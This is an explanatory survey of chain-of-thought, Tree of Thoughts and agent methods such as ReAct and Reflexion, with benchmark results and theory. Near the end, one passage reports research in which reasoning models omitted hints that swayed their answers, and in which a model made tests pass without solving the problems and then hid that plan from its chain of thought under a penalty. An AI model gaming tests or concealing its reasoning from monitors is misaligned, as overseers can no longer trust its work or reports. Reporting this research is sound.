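# Chain, Tree and Graph of Thought Prompting in Agents That Receive Feedback

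## What is a reasoning prompt, and what is an agent with feedback?

Chain-of-thought, Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts prompting are ways of making a large language model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes a single sequence of steps. In Tree of Thoughts, it writes several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the better ones. Graph of Thoughts also allows separate lines of reasoning to merge. Researchers introduced all three in 2022 and 2023, mostly for puzzles, arithmetic and exam-style questions, where nothing outside the model responds to what it writes.

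An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions such as a search query or a click and reading what comes back from a website, a code repository or a game. ReAct, Reflexion and tree search over actions add written reasoning to this loop. How much this helps depends a good deal on what kind of information comes back and whether the agent can undo a bad action.

### How a language model produces text

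A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are the units of text that the model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of one, and companies that sell access to models bill by the token. A program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. For an input x and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

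P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The program can always take the most likely token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question may get a different answer each time, and methods that compare several attempts rely on this. A model can write that an earlier step was wrong, but it can't delete the step, which stays in the text and affects everything after it. Errors therefore tend to compound in long chains. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) gives this weakness as one reason to search over alternatives.

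The context is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output. A prompt is the part of the context that a person or program supplies, and a few-shot prompt includes worked examples of the task. The examples don't change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training); the model continues the pattern in its context. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built several kinds of prompt from the same six questions, one of which asks whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The plain prompt gives only the answer after each question. The chain-of-thought prompt adds working before the answer, in this case that the first magazine dates from 1844, the second from 1989, and 1844 is earlier. After six examples in that style, a model usually writes out its working for the next question too. Each piece of working is a thought, an intermediate step that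 changes only the context, and a prompt that leads a model to write thoughts is a reasoning prompt.

Writing out the working helps a language model because the network can do only a limited number of successive steps for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, and each new token takes one pass through those layers whether the question is easy or hard. A longer context gives the layers more positions to process in parallel. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, the longer context doesn't make the pass deeper, and the only way to add steps that build on one another is to write a token and feed it back in.

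One example task is to apply a long list of rearrangements to five objects, one after the other, and report the final order. A model that writes down the running result after each item has one small step to do per pass, while a model that must answer at once has to fit the whole list into a single pass. He et al. trained small transformers on problems like this with lists of 8 to 128 items. Those that wrote the running result solved the problems at every length, and the others succeeded only when the list was short enough for their depth. This agrees with an earlier proof by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, that written steps let a transformer perform serial computation it otherwise couldn't.

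Those results concern what happens as inputs grow, so they don't show whether a particular short question needs intermediate steps. But the effect also appears in school mathematics. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in which the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to answer without intermediate steps.

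### The agent loop

An agent's harness is the program around its model. It sends the context to the model and receives an action, such as a search query. It runs the action in the environment, which is whatever the agent acts on, and gets back an observation, such as a results page, an error message or a description of a room. The harness then adds the action and the observation to the context and calls the model again. Yao and colleagues write the context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. After the next action and observation, the context becomes (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

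A thought is added to the same history but has no effect on the environment, so no new observation follows and the context grows only by the thought. (Some prompts in the ReAct experiments show an "OK." after each thought, which carries no information.) Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, therefore split each step into the probability of a thought given the history and the probability of an action given the history and the thought. Thoughts can improve an agent's behaviour only through the actions that follow them. A trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt.

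A trajectory from WebShop, a simulated online shop, makes this concrete. The instruction asks for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. Yao and colleagues print the run of an agent that writes thoughts:

1. The agent searches for the product in nearly the words of the instruction, and the shop returns a results page. The first item is a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps at $85.
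2. It writes a thought that goes through the first three items, notes what is wrong with each, and settles on checking the third, a banana crisp from another brand.
3. It clicks on that item. The new page offers apple cinnamon among the flavours and a pack of 16 among the sizes.
4. It writes a second thought, that the item has the right options and seems good to buy.
5. It selects the flavour and the size, and clicks Buy.

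The purchase earned the full score of 1.0. An agent given the same prompt without the thoughts made the same search, clicked on the $85 strawberry banana crisps and bought them without choosing a flavour, scoring 0.125. In step 4 of the successful run, the thought names the pack of 6, but the agent then correctly clicks on the pack of 16. A written thought is therefore imperfect evidence of what produced an action.

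*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the formula for the scores. Each instruction asks for certain attributes, certain options and a maximum price. The score is the fraction of these requirements that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that is lower when the product is the wrong type. For example, a request for waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for under $90 has four requirements, so a pair that is right in everything except colour scores 0.75. The agent never sees the list of attributes used to calculate the score, and it receives the score only after the purchase.

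### Where feedback comes from

The agent in the shop received observations at every step and a score at the end. Some methods use neither and rely on the model's own judgement. A harness can prompt the model to rate a partial solution or check its answer for mistakes. This works on any task and requires only extra tokens, but it adds no facts that the model didn't already have. Zhou and colleagues cite research from the same period suggesting that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside help.

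Observations during a task bring in new facts, though some carry little information. ALFWorld, a household game played in text, responds to any failed action with "Nothing happens." In one game that Yao and colleagues reproduce, an agent without thoughts picks up a knife and tries to clean it before walking to the sink. It gets this reply, then revisits the same three countertops and repeats the same commands until the record ends. The reply showed that the action had failed, but not why. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) had also found that their own agent repeated a failed command unless they made it try other wordings.

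A success signal at the end of an attempt is the most reliable information about whether the attempt worked, but the least specific about where it went wrong. It arrives after the attempt is over, so it helps only an agent that gets another try. Researchers often take this signal from the answer key. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) told their question-answering agent after each try whether its answer matched the correct one, and Zhou and colleagues did the same. This is oracle feedback, a signal that comes from the correct answer. A deployed agent would not have it, because the person asking normally doesn't know the answer, so gains from oracle feedback may not carry over to deployed agents.

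Real setups mix these sources of feedback. For programming tasks, Zhou and colleagues had the model write its own tests, ran each candidate program against them and put the results in the context. The test results come from outside the model, but whether the tests check the right thing depends on the model's judgement. On ALFWorld, where the game signals only that a task is complete, Shinn and colleagues added a hand-written rule that counts an attempt as failed if the agent gets the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or takes more than 30 actions.

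### Actions that an agent can and cannot undo

Thoughts are easy to undo, since the harness can cut the context at an earlier point and let the model continue differently. Actions may have lasting effects on the environment. In WebShop, most actions are harmless because the agent can return from an item to the search page or compare several products before it decides. But the Buy action ends the episode, so the agent can't reconsider it.

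An agent can also return to an earlier state by resetting the environment. Shinn and colleagues restart the game after a failed attempt and let the agent try again with notes on what went wrong. Tree search has to return to the middle of an attempt and try a different action from there. Zhou and colleagues argue that many language tasks allow this if the harness copies the earlier text back into the prompt. This works for looking things up on Wikipedia, because reading a page doesn't change it. In WebShop, copying the text doesn't restore the site's current page, but the harness can replay the earlier clicks, because the same clicks always lead to the same pages. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as a limitation of their method.

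The assumption that the environment can be reset is weaker outside a benchmark. Yao and colleagues chose test sites where an agent could do no damage, and point out that their models cannot make real purchases. An agent with a real credit card or access to someone's email can take steps that cannot be undone. It would have to compare its options before taking such a step, using thoughts or read-only actions.

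### The test tasks

The same few benchmarks recur throughout this literature.

HotpotQA is a set of about 113,000 questions that call for facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One example in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) asks which band a member of the rock group Mother Love Bone had previously belonged to, given that he died shortly before the release of its album "Apple". One article identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and another connects him with the band Malfunkshun. Other questions compare two things, such as which of two people is older. In the ReAct experiments, the agent got only the question and three actions: open an article's first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, and submit an answer. Answers are usually scored by exact match with the stored answer, which can mark a correct answer wrong. Yao and colleagues found that some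 stored answers were out of date, including the size of a hotel that had since grown.

In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores in a text game, such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. Shridhar and colleagues defined six types of chore, and most later work reports the share of 134 test games that the agent completes. The test games take place in rooms that do not appear in the training games. Much of the difficulty is in searching for objects, since a game can have more than 50 places to look.

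WebShop holds 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 instructions. Researchers report the average score and the success rate, which is the share of purchases that meet every requirement. Yao and colleagues, who created WebShop, reported in 2022 that skilled human shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time, compared with 29% for their best trained model. An attempt ends when the agent makes a purchase or, in some setups, such as that of *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025), when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

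HumanEval has 164 short Python programming problems. The model writes a function from a description, and hidden tests check the code. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the first submitted program solves. In SWE-bench, which is closer to a programmer's daily work, the agent gets a problem report from a real open-source project, along with the project's code, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

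Several of these tasks are old for the field but still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) evaluates on 500 HotpotQA questions, and *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) evaluates on ALFWorld.

The table compares the main methods. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for one question and returns the most frequent answer. LATS is the tree search over actions by Zhou and colleagues. "Memory" here means what the agent carries from a failed attempt into the next, so the tree of partial solutions that a search keeps while it runs does not count.

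| Method | What it branches over | Uses the environment? | Memory between attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Nothing; one sequence of thoughts | No | No |
| Self-consistency | Whole chains of thought | No | No |
| Tree of Thoughts | Next thoughts in a partial solution | No | No |
| Graph of Thoughts | Thoughts, which it can also merge | No | No |
| ReAct | Nothing; one trajectory | Yes | No |
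| Reflexion | Nothing within an attempt; it retries the whole task | Yes, at least for a success signal | Yes, written reflections |
| LATS | Thoughts and actions | Yes | Yes, failed trajectories and reflections |

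## How does chain-of-thought prompting work, and when does it help?

Chain-of-thought prompting originally put worked examples before the question (Wei, Wang and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single sentence could replace the examples.

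### One problem in three prompts

In one problem from Wei and colleagues' paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The question is how many apples it has now. The table shows three ways to put this question to a model.

| Prompt | Text before the question | Text after the question | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with examples | A question about tennis balls, with the answer 11 | None | 27, which is wrong |
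| Chain of thought, with examples | The same question, with working: 2 cans of 3 balls is 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 | None | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is right |
| Chain of thought, without examples | None | "Let's think step by step." | Working, from which a second prompt extracts the answer |

The version without examples needs a second prompt because the model has seen no examples of how to present its answer. Kojima and colleagues first had the model write out its working. They then gave it the question and that working, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in its output as the answer.

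If x is the prompt, z₁ to zₙ are the thoughts and y is the final answer, the method has two stages:

zᵢ ~ P(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, n

y ~ P(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". A direct prompt has no thoughts, so the model draws y from P(y | x). Neither line includes a check that the thoughts are true. Both teams always took the most likely token instead of drawing at random, so each question got one fixed chain.

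### The first experiments

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of maths problems. They used different examples for the fifth set because it is multiple choice. They compared this prompt with a direct one on several families of models from OpenAI and Google, without further training. On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, the effect depended heavily on model size. The GPT-3 sizes below are what Wei and colleagues assumed.

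| Model | Parameters | Direct prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The best of these scores slightly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 trained on this kind of problem, with a second model to check its solutions. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which made their answers worse. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method needs a model of around 100 billion parameters, though in their results the method already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion.

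That threshold applied to models from 2022. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that Llama-3.1, a 2024 model with only 8 billion parameters, solves 73.6% of GSM8K problems with a chain of thought and 13.8% when it has to answer within 32 tokens. Developers have since trained small models to follow instructions and write out solutions, which probably explains most of the change.

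The gain also depended on how many steps a problem takes. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with either direct or chain-of-thought prompts. On MultiArith, where each problem takes several operations, chain-of-thought prompts raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. The method worked on problems longer than the examples, too. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". After seeing examples with two-word names only, the largest PaLM model got 63% of four-word names right, while direct prompts failed on them.

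Kojima and colleagues tested their version on 12 datasets, mostly with a GPT-3 model called text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, a direct prompt scored 17.7%, and adding "Let's think step by step" raised this to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the same sentence raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompts with eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, but the examples had to be written by hand and suit the task. With worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy on MultiArith was only 27.0%.

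The wording of the added sentence also mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5% accuracy, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing.

Some of the gains Kojima and colleagues reported are artefacts of how they extracted the direct answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, step-by-step prompting appears to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when they extracted the answers with the plainer phrase "The answer is", the direct prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%. Changing the phrase hardly affected the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K.

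Prompts with worked examples are less sensitive to how they are written, at least in arithmetic. Three members of Wei's team independently wrote the working for the same examples, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% or 17.6% on GSM8K depending on the writer, compared with 6.5% without working. Results varied more on other tasks. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, accuracy was 99.6% with one writer's examples and 71.4% with another's. For reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

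### How an early error carries forward

Later thoughts build on earlier ones, even when those are wrong. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, made independent errors and never corrected them, it would solve 0.95² ≈ 90% of the two-step problems but only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the eight-step ones. Real errors are not independent and models sometimes correct themselves, so this calculation only illustrates why long chains are fragile.

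A missing step can lead to a wrong answer just as a false one can. Wei and colleagues describe a problem in which a man sails out at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour. The question is how long the return takes. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model correctly wrote that he sails for three hours, but didn't work out that he had gone 30 miles. It multiplied the three hours by the return speed and answered 18, which is a distance. The 540-billion-parameter model wrote down the 30 miles, divided by 6 and got five hours.

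The team also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. In 46% of them, the chain was almost right except for a small error, such as an arithmetic mistake or one missing step. The other 54% were incoherent or based on a misreading of the problem. Arithmetic mistakes caused only a small part of the larger models' errors. When the researchers passed every equation to a calculator, GPT-3's score rose only from 46.9% to 49.6%, and the largest PaLM model's from 56.9% to 58.6%.

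Kojima and colleagues also found that models prompted without examples sometimes reached the right answer, continued with unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong one. A bad start does more harm in some problems than in arithmetic. In Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, a bad first operation can leave no solution, so Tree of Thoughts tries several first operations.

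### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency deals with occasional errors by running the whole chain many times. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) is based on the observation that a hard problem usually has several ways to reach its one right answer, while wrong chains tend to go wrong in different ways.

They illustrate this with a GSM8K problem. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. Suppose a program samples five chains. Three end in 18, one fails to subtract the baking eggs and ends in 26, and one fails to subtract the breakfast eggs and ends in 24. The program returns 18 because it is the most common answer. Even two correct chains would be enough if the other three all gave different answers. But if the wording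 of a problem leads most chains to misread it in the same way, the program returns a wrong answer.

In terms of probability, the answer one wants is the y with the highest total over all possible chains z:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

There are far too many chains to add up, so the program samples m of them and counts how often each answer a occurs. With aᵢ for the answer of the i-th chain, it returns

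argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(…) equals one if the answers match and zero if they don't. Wang and colleagues used Wei's prompts, drew 40 chains per question and averaged the results over ten runs. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. A much weaker model with 20 billion parameters went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, since voting can't do much when few of the chains are right.

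They also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned higher probability. After correcting for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than counting every chain equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong chains. The model's confidence in a chain was therefore a poor guide to whether it was correct, and agreement between chains was a better one.

Counting votes requires answers that a program can match. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, because the program can compare whatever follows "The answer is". But two good summaries of the same article will almost never match word for word, and neither will two correct programs. Wang and colleagues say that the method could extend to open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two texts agree. The same limit would apply to an agent. It could take a vote on which of six buttons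 to click, but slightly different wordings of the same search query would split the vote.

### Why written steps can help

A written step gives a transformer another pass through its layers and stores an intermediate result that every later pass can use. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the context, a model working on the apple problem only has to add 6 to 3.

One rival explanation that Wei and colleagues tested with LaMDA is that the model benefits merely from producing more tokens. They had it write a row of dots before its answer, with one dot for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% with a direct prompt and 14.3% with a chain of thought. This fits the idea that written steps store results, because a dot is the same token whatever the model has worked out so far.

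Putting the working after the answer didn't help, as the model scored 6.1% on GSM8K. This suggests that the worked examples do more than help the model recall relevant knowledge, since recall should help even when the working comes last. Writing only an equation didn't help either, at 5.4%. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6 when it gave only an equation. When it used sentences, it worked out that the player scored 5 points in the second period and gave the correct total of 9.

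*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a mathematical theory of what the steps add. It examines which problems a transformer with the best possible weights could solve, depending on how many tokens it may write between an input of length n and its answer.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that suitable circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input |
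| About log n | At most slightly more: problems that need very little working memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. It can track the order of five objects through a long list of rearrangements. Deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another is harder. A transformer can't solve this problem in general if it writes no intermediate tokens or only about log n of them, but about n² are enough.

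The positive results come from a construction in which the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token for each step of the machine. The written tokens serve as its memory, and the attention layers look up the earlier entry that the next step needs. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens, then

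TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and the right side contains those it can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. The length of a chain of thought is therefore a resource much like running time.

The claims about what transformers cannot do rely on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, for example that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem a finite-state machine can solve. The results also assume that the model's internal numbers have only about log n bits of precision. The constructions use an idealised form of attention and slightly modified normalisation between layers.

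*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) had proved something similar for particular problems, including solving systems of linear equations modulo a prime number. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on how width grows with problem size, there is a problem size at which no transformer within those limits can solve these systems if it must answer at once. With written steps, a transformer of constant size is enough. This result has the same limit on precision and again depends on an unproved conjecture.

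These theorems concern what weights could exist, and training may not find them. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) points out that the models Feng and colleagues trained on written steps for problems with up to 15 numbers could handle only up to 18.

The theorems also have little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. A related theorem from 2024 guarantees that a transformer without written steps fails at a long enough chain of dependent operations. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* calculates that, for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, this guarantee starts at prompts of about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, while the benchmark questions have a few hundred or a few thousand.

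Direct answers do get worse with each extra step on real questions, though. The same paper sorts GSM8K problems by the number of calculations they require and gives the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5:

| Calculations needed | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row has only 14 problems, but the pattern is similar on MATH, a set of competition problems. Memorised answers don't explain the gap, since it remained when the problems had new names and numbers. This comparison can't separate the effect of the steps' content from that of the extra computation, because the model that wrote out its working also produced far more tokens. Wei's test with dots suggests that the content matters, although it used a much older model that hadn't been trained to make use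 of dots.

### Where the gain lies

If written steps mainly help with serial computation, they should help most in mathematics and logic and much less with recalling a fact. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this against published results. Of 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024, 110 compared chain-of-thought with direct prompts, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Even that small difference overstates the benefit, because the direct answers used much less computation.

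They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, as HotpotQA's do, they found no overall gain. This limits how much the prompting can help agents that look things up, because more steps won't supply a fact the model doesn't know, and on HotpotQA the model may invent one.

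StrategyQA and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries and similar stories, were exceptions. Performance improved for 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA and for 6 on MuSR. Both datasets contain questions designed to need several steps.

To find out whether chain-of-thought helps more with planning or execution, Sprague and colleagues tested the two separately. In one GSM8K question, Courtney's count of 48 people at an event overstates the true number by 20%, so the plan is a short Python program that divides 48 by 1.2. The model wrote the program and then either stated the answer immediately, worked through the program step by step, or ran it in a Python interpreter. On many datasets, writing a plan and answering immediately produced little of the gain from chain-of-thought. Working through the plan did much better, and using the interpreter did better still in most settings. Written steps help most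 with exact calculation, so a model with access to tools needs them less for that purpose.

Newer results agree that chain-of-thought prompting helps with mathematics. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, three models from 2024 gained 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, but at most 4.6 points on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models already answered 82% to 95% of the ARC questions correctly without it, which left little room for improvement, and they may have seen some of the questions in training. Results on programming were mixed. On the short Python problems of HumanEval, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 23.2 points when it explained before writing the code, while the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.4% to 45.7%. The paper does not explain the drop.

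Written reasoning also makes results worse on some tasks. A survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists learning an artificial grammar from examples, describing faces and learning rules that have exceptions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that people also do worse on some of these tasks when they have to put their thinking into words. For agents, planning is the more worrying case. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites work in which extra reasoning steps made plans worse when the model had nothing to check them against.

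Most of this evidence compares prompts on models that answer directly when told to. Models trained to reason write long chains of thought without being asked, so the choice of prompt matters less for them, but there is still the question of which tasks benefit from the extra tokens.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought can be logically sound without showing how the model got its answer. The model might reach an answer from the question alone and then write a plausible justification. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in a correct GSM8K answer, nearly all were logically sound, but that doesn't establish that they were faithful.

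One way to test whether a model relies on its chain of thought is to alter the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains off partway through or inserted a mistake, then had the model give its final answer. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the steps, the model wasn't relying on them. The results varied widely between tasks, from heavy dependence on the chain to mostly ignoring it. The results above would lead one to expect this, since a model can answer an easy multiple-choice question in a single pass but usually needs to write out the steps of a seven-step calculation.

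Even when the written steps affect the answer, they can omit something else that influenced it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both are reasoning models, so training a model to write long chains had not made the chains complete. The test is weaker evidence about hard problems, where a model has to write out more of its reasoning.

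Training can also make a chain of thought a less complete record of a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks. The model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and its chain of thought often stated the plan. When they added a strong penalty for such thoughts, the model kept cheating but often no longer revealed the plan in its chain of thought. They recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on chains of thought. Anyone who reads an agent's thoughts to find out why it acted should therefore also check them against its actions.

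## How does Tree of Thoughts search through partial solutions?

Because a bad first step stays in a chain of thought, Tree of Thoughts keeps several partial solutions open and continues the ones that look best. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, took the idea from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who from the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree of possibilities. Each point in the tree is a state, which consists of the problem x and the thoughts so far:

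s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]

Each branch adds one more thought to a partial solution. The language model writes the thoughts and usually rates the partial solutions, while an ordinary program stores the tree and picks which partial solution to continue from. The method requires no extra training.

### Four design choices

To apply Tree of Thoughts to a new task, the user first decides how much text counts as one thought. A thought should be short enough for the model to write several different good ones, which rules out a whole book because it is too long to write coherently in one go. It should also be long enough to judge whether it helps, which a single token is not.

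The program then needs several candidates for the next thought. It can sample them by running the same chain-of-thought prompt k times:

z⁽ʲ⁾ ~ P(zᵢ₊₁ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ), for j = 1, …, k

Sampling thoughts independently suits long thoughts, because two samples of a paragraph are rarely alike. Samples of a short equation would often be identical, so for short thoughts the program uses a "propose" prompt, which makes the model list different next steps in a single output.

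The state evaluator estimates which partial solutions are worth continuing. It can score each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a word such as "sure" or "impossible". Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 itself as the evaluator and prompted it to try a few quick continuations and apply common sense. For instance, the numbers 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach it. When quality is hard to score, as with a plan for a story, the model can compare the candidates and vote for one, and the program counts the votes from several runs.

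That leaves the search algorithm. The table gives the choices that Yao and colleagues made for their three tasks.

| | Game of 24 | Creative writing | 5×5 crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thought | An equation | A short plan | A word for one clue |
| Candidates | Propose | Sample | Propose |
| Evaluation | Score each state | Vote | Check each remaining clue |
| Search | Breadth-first, keeping 5 states | Breadth-first, keeping 1 state | Depth-first, up to 100 steps |

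### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search advances all its partial solutions by one thought at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For every state in the set, generate up to k next thoughts. Each of them makes a new state.
3. Evaluate all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the states contain T thoughts, then write the answer from the best one.

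Standard breadth-first search keeps every state, but the version that keeps at most b states per level is a beam search. It evaluates at most b × k new states per level, however deep the tree becomes, but it can never return to a state it has dropped.

Depth-first search follows one line until it ends or looks hopeless:

1. From the current state, generate up to k next thoughts and sort them, most promising first.
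2. Evaluate the state that the first candidate leads to. If the score is not above a threshold, prune that state, along with everything that would have followed from it, and try the next candidate.
3. Otherwise, move to the new state and go back to step 1.
4. When a state is a complete solution, record it.
5. When a state has no candidates left, go back to its parent and try the parent's next candidate.

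*Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) describes a separate method with almost the same name, published at about the same time. The model generates one step at a time, and a checker tests each step. For Sudoku, the checker is a program that applies the rules. A controller returns to the parent state if the board breaks a rule or if the search has already tried more than five continuations from that board. With GPT-3.5, the method solved all ten puzzles on a 3×3 grid, nine of ten on 4×4 and eight of ten on 5×5, while prompts with worked examples solved about half of the larger puzzles. Long's checker applies the rules without error, but it can't tell whether a legal board still has a solution. Yao and colleagues' evaluator does judge whether a partial solution can still succeed, though it can be wrong.

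### One game on three levels

In Game of 24, the player can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and must use each of the four numbers exactly once. The table shows a shortened search for 4, 9, 10 and 13 that keeps two states per level. Yao and colleagues give the solution, but the other candidates and the ratings are illustrative.

| Level | Numbers before | Thought | Numbers left | Rating | Result |
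|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure | Kept |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Maybe | Kept |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible | Pruned |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Sure | Kept |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | Sure | Kept |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | | Solved |

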